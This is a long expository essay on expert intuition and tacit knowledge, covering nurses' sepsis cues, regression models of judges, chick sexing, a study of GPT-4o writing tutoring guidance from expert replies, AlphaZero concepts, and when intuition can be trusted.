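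Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of nurses in neonatal intensive care is the method's best-known success. These nurses could recognise sepsis before a blood test detected it. Sepsis is an infection that spreads through the body and can quickly kill a premature baby.

The researchers interviewed 17 registered nurses, who had on average 13 years of nursing experience and about eight in neonatal intensive care. They first asked each nurse to describe, in her own words, incidents in which her skill had made an important difference to a baby. The nurses either left out the cues they had used or described them very vaguely. According to Klein, they attributed their judgments to intuition or experience. The researchers then asked specific questions about the same incidents, and the nurses named many more signs of illness.

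In *The Power of Intuition* (2003), Klein retells the case of a premature baby with sepsis. The baby's temperature had been falling slightly during the shift. She was sleepy, her colour was a little off, her belly was slightly rounded, and a small cut on her heel, from a blood sample, was still bleeding. The trainee looking after her had noticed these signs and had an innocent explanation for some of them. She blamed the bleeding on a badly taken sample, for example, and had turned up the heat in the incubator. An experienced nurse walked past, thought the baby looked wrong, and alerted the doctor.

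The trainee could have named every cue in this case, but she did not know that these small signs mean something when they occur together. A list of cues is therefore not enough to teach someone the judgment without an explanation of how the cues combine.

Some of the cues were the opposite of what a nurse would expect from treating adults. Adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, whereas premature babies become less so. An experienced nurse would worry if a baby who had always cried when lifted onto the scales one day did not. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook causes that involve the absence of an event, such as the missing cry, which may help explain why nurses did not mention such cues until someone asked about particular babies.

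Crandall and Getchell-Reiter searched medical research and nursing textbooks for 70 cues that nurses had used to recognise infections correctly. Of these cues, 25 did not appear in any of the sources. This is the strongest part of the study because the nurses can't have been repeating what they had read, though they might have been repeating what their colleagues told them.

The researchers also planned to have both experienced and novice nurses judge how valid and useful the results were, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a website that lists research funding.

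The follow-up that Kahneman and Klein mention, in which nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, was a less demanding test than it sounds. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, the outsiders agreed closely with the readers even when both were wrong, because they had the same ideas about what matters. Nurses at two hospitals may too. Their agreement is good evidence that experienced nurses believe in these cues, but a better test of the cues themselves would be to record them in many babies before anyone knew which ones were infected. Researchers could then calculate how often each cue appeared in babies who turned out to be healthy, which they can't do from interviews about memorable cases.

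### The officer with a sixth sense

A fire officer ordered his crew out of a house before the floor collapsed, and credited a "sixth sense" for the decision. He remembered the heat, the quiet and the flames that water didn't put out, but at the time he couldn't have said how they were connected, because he didn't know the fire was in the basement below him.

Klein explained the connection in *Sources of Power* (1998). The main fire was under the officer's feet. The floor muffled its noise but let the heat through, and the water was hitting only a small part of the fire. This explains very well why the cues were good ones, but the explanation is Klein's, and the officer could not have had it in mind at the time.

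His account can be accurate in Ericsson and Simon's sense without explaining his decision. He probably noticed the heat and the quiet, but he may have ordered the retreat simply because the fire kept coming back after his crew sprayed it. The silence may have become important to him only afterwards. The interview can't show whether this is what happened.

### The claim that experts leave out 70%

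A few small studies are the source of the claim, common in writing on training, that experts leave out about 70% of what they know when they describe their work. Most of those studies measured something narrower.

In a 1994 study, Chin-Jung Chao and Gavriel Salvendy recorded six expert programmers as they worked on difficult problems and then asked them to explain what they had done. According to a 2008 review by the educational psychologist Richard Clark and his colleagues, no single programmer reported more than 41% of the actions involved in diagnosing faults, 53% of those involved in fixing them, or 29% of those involved in interpreting programs. Together, the six accounts covered 87%, 88% and 62% respectively, so the other programmers were able to report much of what any one of them left out.

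Clark and colleagues found a similar figure with surgeons in 2012. Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt into a damaged leg artery. Four described it from memory, five had surgical instruments and visual aids to hand, and one took part in a structured interview called a cognitive task analysis. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The researchers judged completeness against the description from the interview, after another surgeon had approved it, which gave the interview a large advantage.

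In a third study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. They compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps based on detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the surgeons who were filmed left out 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The list had only five decisions, so a typical surgeon left out three or four of them.

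The later interviews are more informative about what the surgeons were able to say. The surgeons described 44% of the steps when they spoke freely and 66% when the interviewer prompted them. The interviewer could therefore easily recover some of what they had omitted, perhaps because they had thought the students already knew it or could see it. The remaining third is harder to interpret, because a surgeon may do a step without being able to describe it, or may do the operation differently from the list.

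These studies support the claim that experts who explain a procedure without help leave out a lot, especially about decisions. They don't show that 70% of expertise is beyond words, because the researchers could count only steps that at least one expert had described or that an observer could see.

### Whether novices learn from the interviews

If the knowledge elicited from experts is useful, novices who receive it should perform better. This prediction relates to sense (d), although real courses almost always include practice and feedback as well as the experts' statements.

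In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found that people whose training was based on cognitive task analysis scored on average 0.87 standard deviations higher than comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average trainee above about 81% of the comparison group. The effect is large, but it comes from relatively few studies, and the results varied a great deal with the type of analysis and the setting.

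In a 2004 trial, George Velmahos and colleagues randomly assigned 26 new surgical interns to learn how to insert a tube into a large vein, either through a course based on cognitive task analysis or in the traditional way, on the job. With real patients, interns from the course completed 12.6 of 14 steps on a checklist, compared with 7.5 for the others, and needed about three attempts to find the vein instead of six. The course worked much better than learning on the job, but it also let interns practise safely in a skills laboratory, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the experts' knowledge.

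For a fair test of the interviews, both groups should have the same amount of practice and feedback, and only one should receive the cues elicited in the interviews. Ideally, the other group would receive an explanation that an ordinary expert gave without such an interview, so that the comparison would measure what the interview adds.

Another way to teach expert judgment is to let novices compare their thinking with an expert's. Klein (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describes a method that starts with a written scenario. At several points, trainees rank options, such as which action to take or which cue to watch, and write down their reasons. They then read how experts thought about the same options. Trainees can learn from these examples without anyone having to turn the experts' knowledge into general rules. But if success means agreeing more closely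 with the experts' rankings, trainees will also score better by copying the experts' mistakes.

Successful training doesn't prove that experts use the method it teaches. In 2000, Alma Schaafstal and colleagues published a study of technicians who repair complex equipment. They combined observations of technicians at work with existing research on troubleshooting to develop a systematic method for finding faults. Technicians who learned it solved twice as many problems as those with traditional training. The method was a good way to find faults, so it would have helped even if no expert had ever worked that way.

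### Testing whether an expert used a cue

A cue's validity doesn't show whether an expert used it. Checking babies' medical records would show whether a nurse's cues predict infection, but not whether they caused her suspicion. Agreement between experts can't show that either, for the reason illustrated by Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method to derive nursing student training requirements*, combined critical decision interviews with a formal process for reaching consensus among experts. This is a sensible way to decide what to teach students about sepsis, but it can't reveal what prompted any particular judgment.

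An interview is more believable if the nurse mentions a cue that isn't in any textbook and that other people wouldn't guess, because she is then less likely to be constructing a plausible reason. Researchers could test whether other people would guess a cue by giving the same case to doctors, or to nurses from other specialties, and asking which cues an experienced neonatal nurse would use. Cues that only the neonatal nurses named would pass Nisbett and Wilson's test, provided that they also influenced the nurses' judgments.

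The best way to find out whether experts use a particular cue is to change it and see whether their judgment changes. Bruce Abernethy and David Russell did this with badminton players in 1987. They showed players film of an opponent's stroke, hid parts of the picture, and asked where the shuttle would land. The results indicated that novices got useful information only from the racket, while experts also used the arm that held it. This is much better evidence than the players' own reports, because hiding something they don't use wouldn't change their predictions.

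Researchers could do something similar with nurses, using simulated babies or written cases in which only one sign differs. They could also test the fire officer's account in a simulator by giving commanders the same heat and persistent flames but varying the noise. If commanders ordered a retreat equally often in loud and quiet rooms, the quiet was probably not their reason for leaving.

These experiments would be harder than the one with badminton players, because the nurses' cues work in combination. A sleepy baby may not worry a nurse unless the baby's temperature is also falling, so researchers who changed only the sleepiness could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. Ten signs that can each be present or absent form 1,024 combinations, far more than a nurse could judge in one sitting. Researchers can use the interviews to choose which combinations to try first.

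## Recovering an expert's rules from the expert's decisions

Researchers can also ignore what experts say and study only their decisions. If researchers have enough of an expert's judgments and know which cues were present in each case, they can look for a rule that would have produced the same judgments. This is articulation in sense (c), analysis, and it doesn't depend on the expert's memory or choice of words.

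### A model of the judge

The usual method is linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the expert's judgments. Psychologists call the resulting formula a model of the judge.

Suppose a college admissions officer rates applicants from 0 to 100 after seeing their marks out of ten for an exam, an essay and an interview. The officer has rated eight applicants, and every mark is either 4 or 8.

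| Applicant | Exam | Essay | Interview | Officer's rating | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 39 | 36 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 46 | 48 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 8 | 55 | 52 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 4 | 55 | 56 |
| F | 8 | 4 | 8 | 68 | 68 |
| G | 8 | 8 | 4 | 62 | 60 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 8 | 71 | 72 |

Each combination of marks occurs once, so we can work out the weights by hand. The four applicants with an 8 in the exam have an average rating of 64, and the four with a 4 have an average of 44. Four extra exam marks are therefore worth 20 points, or 5 points per mark. The same calculation gives 1 point per mark for the essay and 3 for the interview, so the formula is 5 × exam + 1 × essay + 3 × interview. (Regression normally adds a constant, which is zero here.) For a new applicant with 7 in the exam, 9 for the essay and 5 in the interview, it predicts a rating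 of 35 + 9 + 15 = 59.

Real cases seldom form such a neat pattern, so a computer has to find the weights. The calculation uses the officer's ratings, not how the applicants later did at college, so it can reproduce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one. To pass test (c), the formula also has to predict ratings that were not used to fit it, so researchers normally set some cases aside.

### Goldberg's clinicians

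The classic study is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Goldberg was interested in settings where nobody reliably records outcomes, such as a suicide prevention centre whose staff only sometimes learn what happened to a caller. Researchers in such settings can't fit a formula to the outcomes, but they can fit one to the staff's judgments. To test whether such a formula would help, Goldberg needed a task where he knew the right answers.

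Goldberg used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients had clear diagnoses, slightly less than half of them psychotic and the rest neurotic. Using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, 29 clinicians rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings. He measured accuracy as the correlation with the actual diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

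| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

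Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians whose judgments they modeled. This was still true when Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the patients and tested them on the other half. When he fitted them to only 86 patients and tested them on the remaining 775, 21 were more accurate than their clinicians.

The improvement was consistent but small, averaging about 0.03. It also varied between hospitals, and in one sample of 181 patients the typical clinician did better than the typical formula (0.20 against 0.13).

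### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

A copy of a clinician can be more accurate than the clinician, even though it is made without any information about the right answers, because people are inconsistent. The admissions officer might give the same applicant 64 on Monday and 55 on a tired Friday, while the formula gives 59 both days. This random variation can only make judgments less accurate, and the formula removes it while keeping the officer's general policy.

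The formula also leaves out anything the expert does that a weighted sum can't express. In the example, applicants A and C differ only in their essays, and the officer rated C lower even though C's essay is better. This may have been a slip, or the officer may have suspected that someone else wrote a strong essay for an applicant with a weak exam and interview, which would be a sensible way to read one cue in light of the others. The formula doesn't reproduce the lower rating in either case.

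Goldberg calculated how these gains and losses balance using the lens model equation, which psychologists had worked out in the 1960s:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the true diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the scores.
- Rs is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the formula fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas, so it is high if the clinician's policy resembles the best one.
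- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the clinician makes good use of combinations of scores, for example.

For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to 0.05, and their sum is close to the observed accuracy of 0.28. A formula is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1, which raises the first part to 0.31 and reduces the second to zero. The formulas therefore gained 0.07 from consistency and lost 0.05 by leaving out something the clinicians knew. The gain was larger than the loss on this task, but it need not be on others.

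Goldberg's results for the group fit this explanation. Averaging 29 people's ratings cancels most of their random slips but keeps the combinations they agree on. The average was more accurate than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to the average was slightly less accurate than the average itself, as we would expect if little inconsistency remained. Kahneman and Klein regard inconsistency as the only plausible explanation for the formulas' success.

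Later studies found the same effect on many other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments in total. The version published under the same title in 2008 covers 249 tasks in 86 papers. In the 2007 version, people's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, compared with 0.64 for the formulas fitted to those judgments. The formulas' figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from the lens model equation and not from tests on new cases.

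They also found that formulas had a smaller advantage when the judges had more expertise, and when the judges had to work out the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. On tasks with more than three cues, people who had to find the cues reached an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for people who received them. C was also higher when people found their own cues (0.13 against 0.03), which suggests they were using information the researchers had not included in the formula.

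Goldberg's clinicians received everything they needed as 11 numbers on a page, so a formula could use the same information. A nurse at an incubator has to notice that a baby's colour is slightly off before anyone can give it a weight in a formula. Goldberg's study is therefore limited evidence about nurses and fire commanders. Most of the tasks in the meta-analysis came from laboratory experiments, and only 48 came from field studies.

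### Predicting a judgment without describing it

Psychologists call a model of the judge paramorphic, meaning that it reproduces the expert's judgments without describing the thinking behind them. Suppose another admissions officer sorts the eight applicants into two piles by exam mark, sorts each pile by interview mark, and uses the essay only to settle ties. This officer never adds marks together but would rank the applicants in the same order as the formula. We can't tell from the ranking which procedure the officer used. To find out, we would need to ask the officer or find applicants whom the two procedures would rank differently.

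Goldberg describes an experiment that supports this point more strongly. Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson taught people to judge objects that varied in size, shape and colour. They deliberately chose a rule in which the effect of one feature depended on the others, so a weighted sum was the wrong description of the task. By the end of training, one participant's judgments correlated 0.84 with the right answers. A weighted sum fitted to that person's judgments still did better, with a correlation of 0.89.

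Many experts do use cues in combination. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 published factors. Using a statistical method that can detect combinations, he found that both brokers relied on them substantially. Clinicians generally believed that a personality profile has to be read as a pattern, and Goldberg's positive value of C suggests that they gained a little by reading profiles this way.

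### Whether judges know their own weights

Researchers can also compare a fitted formula with the expert's own account. They ask the expert to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then check the answer against the fitted weights. The admissions officer in the example might give 40 points to the exam, 30 to the essay and 30 to the interview. The fitted weights on the same scale are 56, 11 and 33, so the officer has greatly overstated the importance of the essay.

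Studies of expert judgment often find only modest agreement between the weights experts state and the weights fitted to their judgments. In the 1979 study *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, formulas with fitted weights reproduced people's judgments more accurately than formulas with the weights those people stated. This is partly inevitable, since regression weights are calculated to fit the judgments as closely as possible. Agreement also depended on the kind of policy people described. When the stated policy was essentially a weighted sum, its predictions correlated highly with those of the fitted formula.

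People may also know more about their weights than they can state when asked. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that many people could pick out their own policy from a set that included other people's. Similarly, the chess players who never mentioned their chunks could draw lines around them when asked.

When an expert's stated weights differ from the fitted ones, the fitted weights may be the ones that are wrong. If nearly every applicant who does well in the exam also does well in the interview, regression can't reliably show which of the two marks the officer is using. It may give most of the weight to the exam when the officer cares about the interview. *Error Parsing* raises a related problem with G, the lens model's measure of how closely a judge's policy resembles the best one. Correlations between the cues can affect G more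 than the judge's weights do.

Experts may not have a single set of weights to report, either. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that when cues overlap, people can rely on one in some cases and another in others. A nurse might use a baby's colour when the light is good and its movements when it isn't. Regression would average the two approaches into one set of weights, which might not describe what she did in any particular case.

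### Finding the cue itself

Regression can only weigh cues that someone has listed and measured, and for many skills the hard part is finding out what the cues are. In 1940, Britain feared invasion and set up centres to train people to recognise aircraft. According to Horsey, the enthusiasts who could already do this had no idea how they had learned it or how to pass it on, so the trainers had to develop their courses partly by trial and error.

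Biederman and Shiffrar faced the same problem with chick sexing. Their one-page rule came mostly from analysis, sense (c), since they noticed for themselves that the bump is convex only in males. But they might never have noticed it without first interviewing an expert, sense (b), who showed them where to look.

The cue was a good one to put into words because it hardly changes with the viewing angle. A convex bump looks convex from almost anywhere, whereas its apparent length or curvature depends on where the viewer stands. People also tell convex from concave quickly but judge exact curvature poorly. Biederman and Shiffrar give a similar rule for Cold War tanks. In the set of seven they show, a reader can pick out all the Warsaw Pact tanks by checking whether the rear of the turret is completely rounded.

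Sexers took months or years to learn the job, even though one page can teach so much. They practised on live birds while an expert checked their decisions, and they described what they learned as a long list of "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than 1,000. Rare types mattered because hatcheries demanded very high accuracy. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each bird they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake.

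Biederman and Shiffrar think chick sexers need to remember particular types for the rare birds on which the shape of the bump is hard to see. They suggest that an album of these cases, with the informative part marked, could save years of waiting for them to turn up. On this view, the skill consists of a simple rule for most birds and remembered examples for the rest.

The photographs also represent the real task poorly. On the job, the professionals' best accuracy averaged 99.4%, a figure hatcheries could verify because they paid by results. On the pictures, the professionals scored 72%. Rare types explain part of this gap. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how often its type occurs among real chicks, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. The professionals never misjudged the most common types, but all five got one female wrong because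 the camera angle made a concave bump look convex.

The instructed novices' errors correlated with the professionals' errors at 0.82. When Biederman and Shiffrar split the professionals into two groups at random, the correlation between the groups was only 0.57. That figure is rough because there were only five professionals, but the instructed novices' errors resembled the professionals' at least as closely as the professionals' errors resembled each other's.

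### Steps inferred from tutors' replies

Biederman and Shiffrar had to spot the pattern themselves. A language model can now read hundreds of an expert's decisions and write the pattern it finds as instructions. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether these instructions are better than the ones experts give.

They used online maths lessons for children in grades one to five. In each excerpt, a child makes a mistake and a novice tutor replies. One child, for example, says that Mike has 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. An earlier research team had asked expert tutors what they would have said instead, and in this case the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

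The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a list of options, and the strategies include giving a hint, simplifying the question and encouraging the student. Cho and colleagues treated this framework as the best account experts could give of their knowledge.

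They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe how expert tutors think, in three versions. For one, it saw no lessons and had to rely on what it had learned in training. For another, it read 320 excerpts with both the novices' and the experts' replies, and could write as many steps as it liked. For the third, it read the same excerpts but had to write exactly three steps, to match the experts' framework. When it could write freely, it produced eight steps:

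1. Identify the student's mistake.
2. Begin the reply by acknowledging the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
8. End with positive reinforcement.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each set of steps to write replies to 122 mistakes it had not seen before. GPT-4o also rated the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they seemed. Replies written with the eight steps scored highest, averaging 0.25 points more than those written with the experts' framework.

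For the second experiment, Cho and colleagues recruited 500 adults online who had never taught or tutored maths, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Each participant read one set of steps, or none, and then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies for usefulness and care, and the researchers compared each score with the score for an expert's reply to the same mistake. The table leaves out participants whom the researchers excluded for not following instructions or not paying attention.

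| Guidance | Participants | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing lessons | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from lessons | 94 | 0.46 |
| Experts' three-step framework | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps, from lessons | 91 | −0.09 |

Participants who read the eight steps scored about as high as the experts and 0.52 points higher than those who read the experts' framework, a statistically reliable difference. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model extracted knowledge from the experts' behaviour that the experts had struggled to state.

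The details support a more modest conclusion. Almost all of the reliable advantage over the experts' framework was in how caring the replies seemed (a difference of 0.82 points), and the two groups did not differ reliably in usefulness. About 60% of the replies from the group with the eight steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", as the second step instructs, compared with about 40% in the group whose steps GPT-4o had written without seeing lessons.

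Expert tutors could probably tell a beginner to "start by praising the child's effort". Their framework includes encouragement, but only as one option in a long list. Such a list may suit a researcher classifying replies, but a beginner needs to know what to write first. The experiment therefore compares two formats as well as two sources of knowledge. When GPT-4o had to fit what it had learned into three steps, its advantage over the experts' framework disappeared, which suggests that the format mattered a great deal. A fairer test would ask the experts, or a good editor working from their interviews, to write eight concrete instructions for beginners.

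Cho and colleagues also replaced the eight steps with general advice on handling wrong answers, taken from the websites of two American colleges, and had GPT-4o write replies using it. Overall, these replies scored about as well as those based on the eight steps. They were less useful, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, but seemed at least as caring. When the researchers repeated the comparison with steps drawn from all 420 available lessons, the replies based on the steps scored higher overall. So the model had probably learned something specific to teaching maths, but the researchers never gave the general advice to human novices.

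The ratings are a further weakness, because GPT-4o both wrote the steps and rated the replies. The results were similar when the researchers had Grok, a model from another company, rate the replies. Two Claude models from Anthropic also largely reproduced the first experiment when they did all the work, although an older and weaker Claude model did not. Eight experienced human tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness alone. The tutors rated too few replies to repeat the comparison between groups.

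GPT-4o rated the experts' own replies in the first experiment only about 0.04 points higher than the replies it wrote with no guidance. GPT-4o may already be as good as an expert at this task, or its ratings may reward friendly, complete answers and miss what makes an expert's short reply work for a particular child. Nobody measured whether any child learned more, and the novices replied to only five mistakes in a single session.

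The study also doesn't test sense (c) directly, because Cho and colleagues measured the quality of the replies, not whether the steps predict what an expert would say next. The results are closer to sense (d), teaching, because they show that a model can turn a record of experts' decisions into instructions that help beginners, without anyone interviewing the experts.

### Concepts taught through positions

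Some patterns may have no convenient description in words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached a superhuman level in chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Nobody had taught it the concepts that chess players use, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had developed others that people could learn.

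They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a pattern across the numbers it computes for a position. Their method searches for the pattern that involves as few of these numbers as possible and occurs with a certain kind of plan. They then discarded most of the concepts they found. A concept had to be new, meaning that it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. It also had to be teachable, meaning that it helped another AI program that had not known the concept to choose moves.

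For each remaining concept, the researchers chose positions that illustrated it well. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. With only four players and no comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts. A player who has just seen several surprising retreats may simply start looking for surprising moves.

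Schut and colleagues say that communicating such concepts may require new language. They avoided the problem by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. So the players may have learned the concepts behind AlphaZero's choices, but nobody put those concepts into words.

A set of positions is therefore not a form of articulation, although anyone can copy it and pass it on without the expert, as they could a statement. Examples work only for people who can already see what the examples have in common. A beginner would probably learn very little from the same positions, because the grandmasters supplied most of the knowledge needed to understand the queen's retreat. Teaching by example doesn't meet sense (d), which requires that the statement alone be enough for a novice.

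Examples are also much harder to check than a written rule. A person with Biederman and Shiffrar's page can use the rule to classify a new picture as male or female, and a second person can verify the answer. Someone given AlphaZero's positions must acquire the skill before they can tell whether a new position belongs in the set, and if two grandmasters disagreed, the examples wouldn't settle it.

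In practice, teachers usually combine words and examples. The page for novice chick sexers described males as round like a ball or a watermelon and included sketches of both sexes. In Cho and colleagues' second experiment, every participant saw the same three lessons with an expert's reply. The group given no steps or explanation later wrote the worst replies. That group may also have included more careless participants, since the attention check asked about the steps and could hardly have applied to people who had none. Three examples are also very few, and a beginner might learn much more from 300.

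## When an intuition deserves trust

Fire commanders and chess masters often make good judgments within seconds, but experienced clinicians can be less accurate than a simple formula. Separate groups of psychologists studied the successes and the failures, and they drew opposite lessons about expert intuition. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, leading members of opposite groups, published a joint paper on when such intuition deserves trust.

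### Two traditions

Klein's group studies naturalistic decision making, which is how skilled people decide at work, often under time pressure. They tend to admire experts and look for the cues experts use so that others can learn them, as with the nurses who detected infections in newborns, but they also study failures. The movement took shape after a US Navy cruiser, the *Vincennes*, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress.

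Kahneman's group studies heuristics and biases, which are mental shortcuts and the errors they cause. Its scepticism about experts goes back to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies that predicted outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The studies compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians ignored base rates, meaning how common an outcome is.

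Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching a candidate in field tests and an interview, he felt he knew the man and could predict how he would do in training and combat. Reports from the officer school showed that these assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity.

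Later comparisons between people and formulas were less one-sided than Meehl's. In a 2000 review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas did better in 63 and clinicians in eight, with no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein add that clinicians were not found to miss a highly informative cue in any of this research. The formulas did better mainly by using weak cues consistently.

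### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein agreed that people develop skilled intuitions only under two conditions:

1. **The environment provides valid cues.** There must be stable relationships between cues that someone could identify objectively and later events, or between those cues and the results of possible actions.
2. **The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues.** This requires prolonged practice, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

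If both conditions hold, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to become skilled eventually. Someone without the opportunity to learn may still have a correct intuition, but only by luck.

An environment can have high validity and still involve a lot of chance, as poker does. Suppose a player in Texas hold'em has four hearts, needs a fifth to win, and has one card to come. Nine of the 46 cards the player can't see are hearts, so the chance of winning is about 20%. If staying in costs $10 and winning would bring a profit of $60, the bet gains $3.70 on average (0.196 × 60 − 0.804 × 10), although the player will lose four times out of five. The player can use the cues to reliably identify a good bet, but not to predict who will win a particular hand. A player who judged this bet by its most recent result would usually conclude, wrongly, that it was a bad one, so people need more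 practice when more chance is involved.

The second condition depends on the first. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

Traders who pick stocks have years of practice and see new prices every day, but without valid cues they can learn very little from this feedback. If public information reliably showed that a share was too cheap, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

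Firefighting probably meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires and imagined many more. This argument from how buildings burn is plausible, but they give no figures for how often commanders predict a collapse correctly. The conditions can also fail at a particular fire. For example, firefighters have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding around its structure is unexpectedly damaged.

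### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, who was known for recognising typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed that the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions. His predictions always came true because he was spreading typhoid with his hands.

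Hogarth calls a learning environment wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and kind when feedback is plentiful and accurate. Hogarth and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases the person later has to judge. In a kind environment the two match, apart from random variation.

They give the example of a personnel manager who hires people with high scores on a test and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed, so the evidence about the test is incomplete. If the company also gives its new recruits excellent mentors, the mentoring will improve their performance and make the test look better than it is. Hiring more people would not correct either error, whereas a poker player can overcome bad luck by playing more hands.

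The physician's case also shows a gap in the two conditions as Kahneman and Klein state them. His feedback was fairly quick and completely clear. As they tell the story, he felt the tongues of patients he already suspected, so in his ward the look of a tongue did predict typhoid. A cue can therefore meet their definition of validity only because the expert acts on it. To rule this out, the cue has to predict the outcome whether or not the expert acts on it. A colleague could have tested this by asking him to predict without touching anyone.

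### Forecasting politics

Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting offers practically no valid cues. They base this on *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' predictions for almost 20 years. According to Collins, a typical question was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and they conclude that the task is impossible.

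This conclusion goes further than Tetlock's data. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say that the book mainly covered forecasts of one to five years and had no direct evidence about longer periods. They also complain that reviewers exaggerated its results. Experts struggled to beat both people from other fields and simple extrapolation, but the book did not show that they were no better than a chimp throwing darts.

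Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters in 1988 and 1997 to predict slow changes up to 25 years ahead, specifically which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would move. Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

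| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly more accurate than the others. They also beat a formula that used the actual rate at which countries changed status, but not which countries changed. Specialists on borders had no advantage. The study was small, with only 15 nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Even so, it casts doubt on the claim that all long-range political forecasting is impossible.

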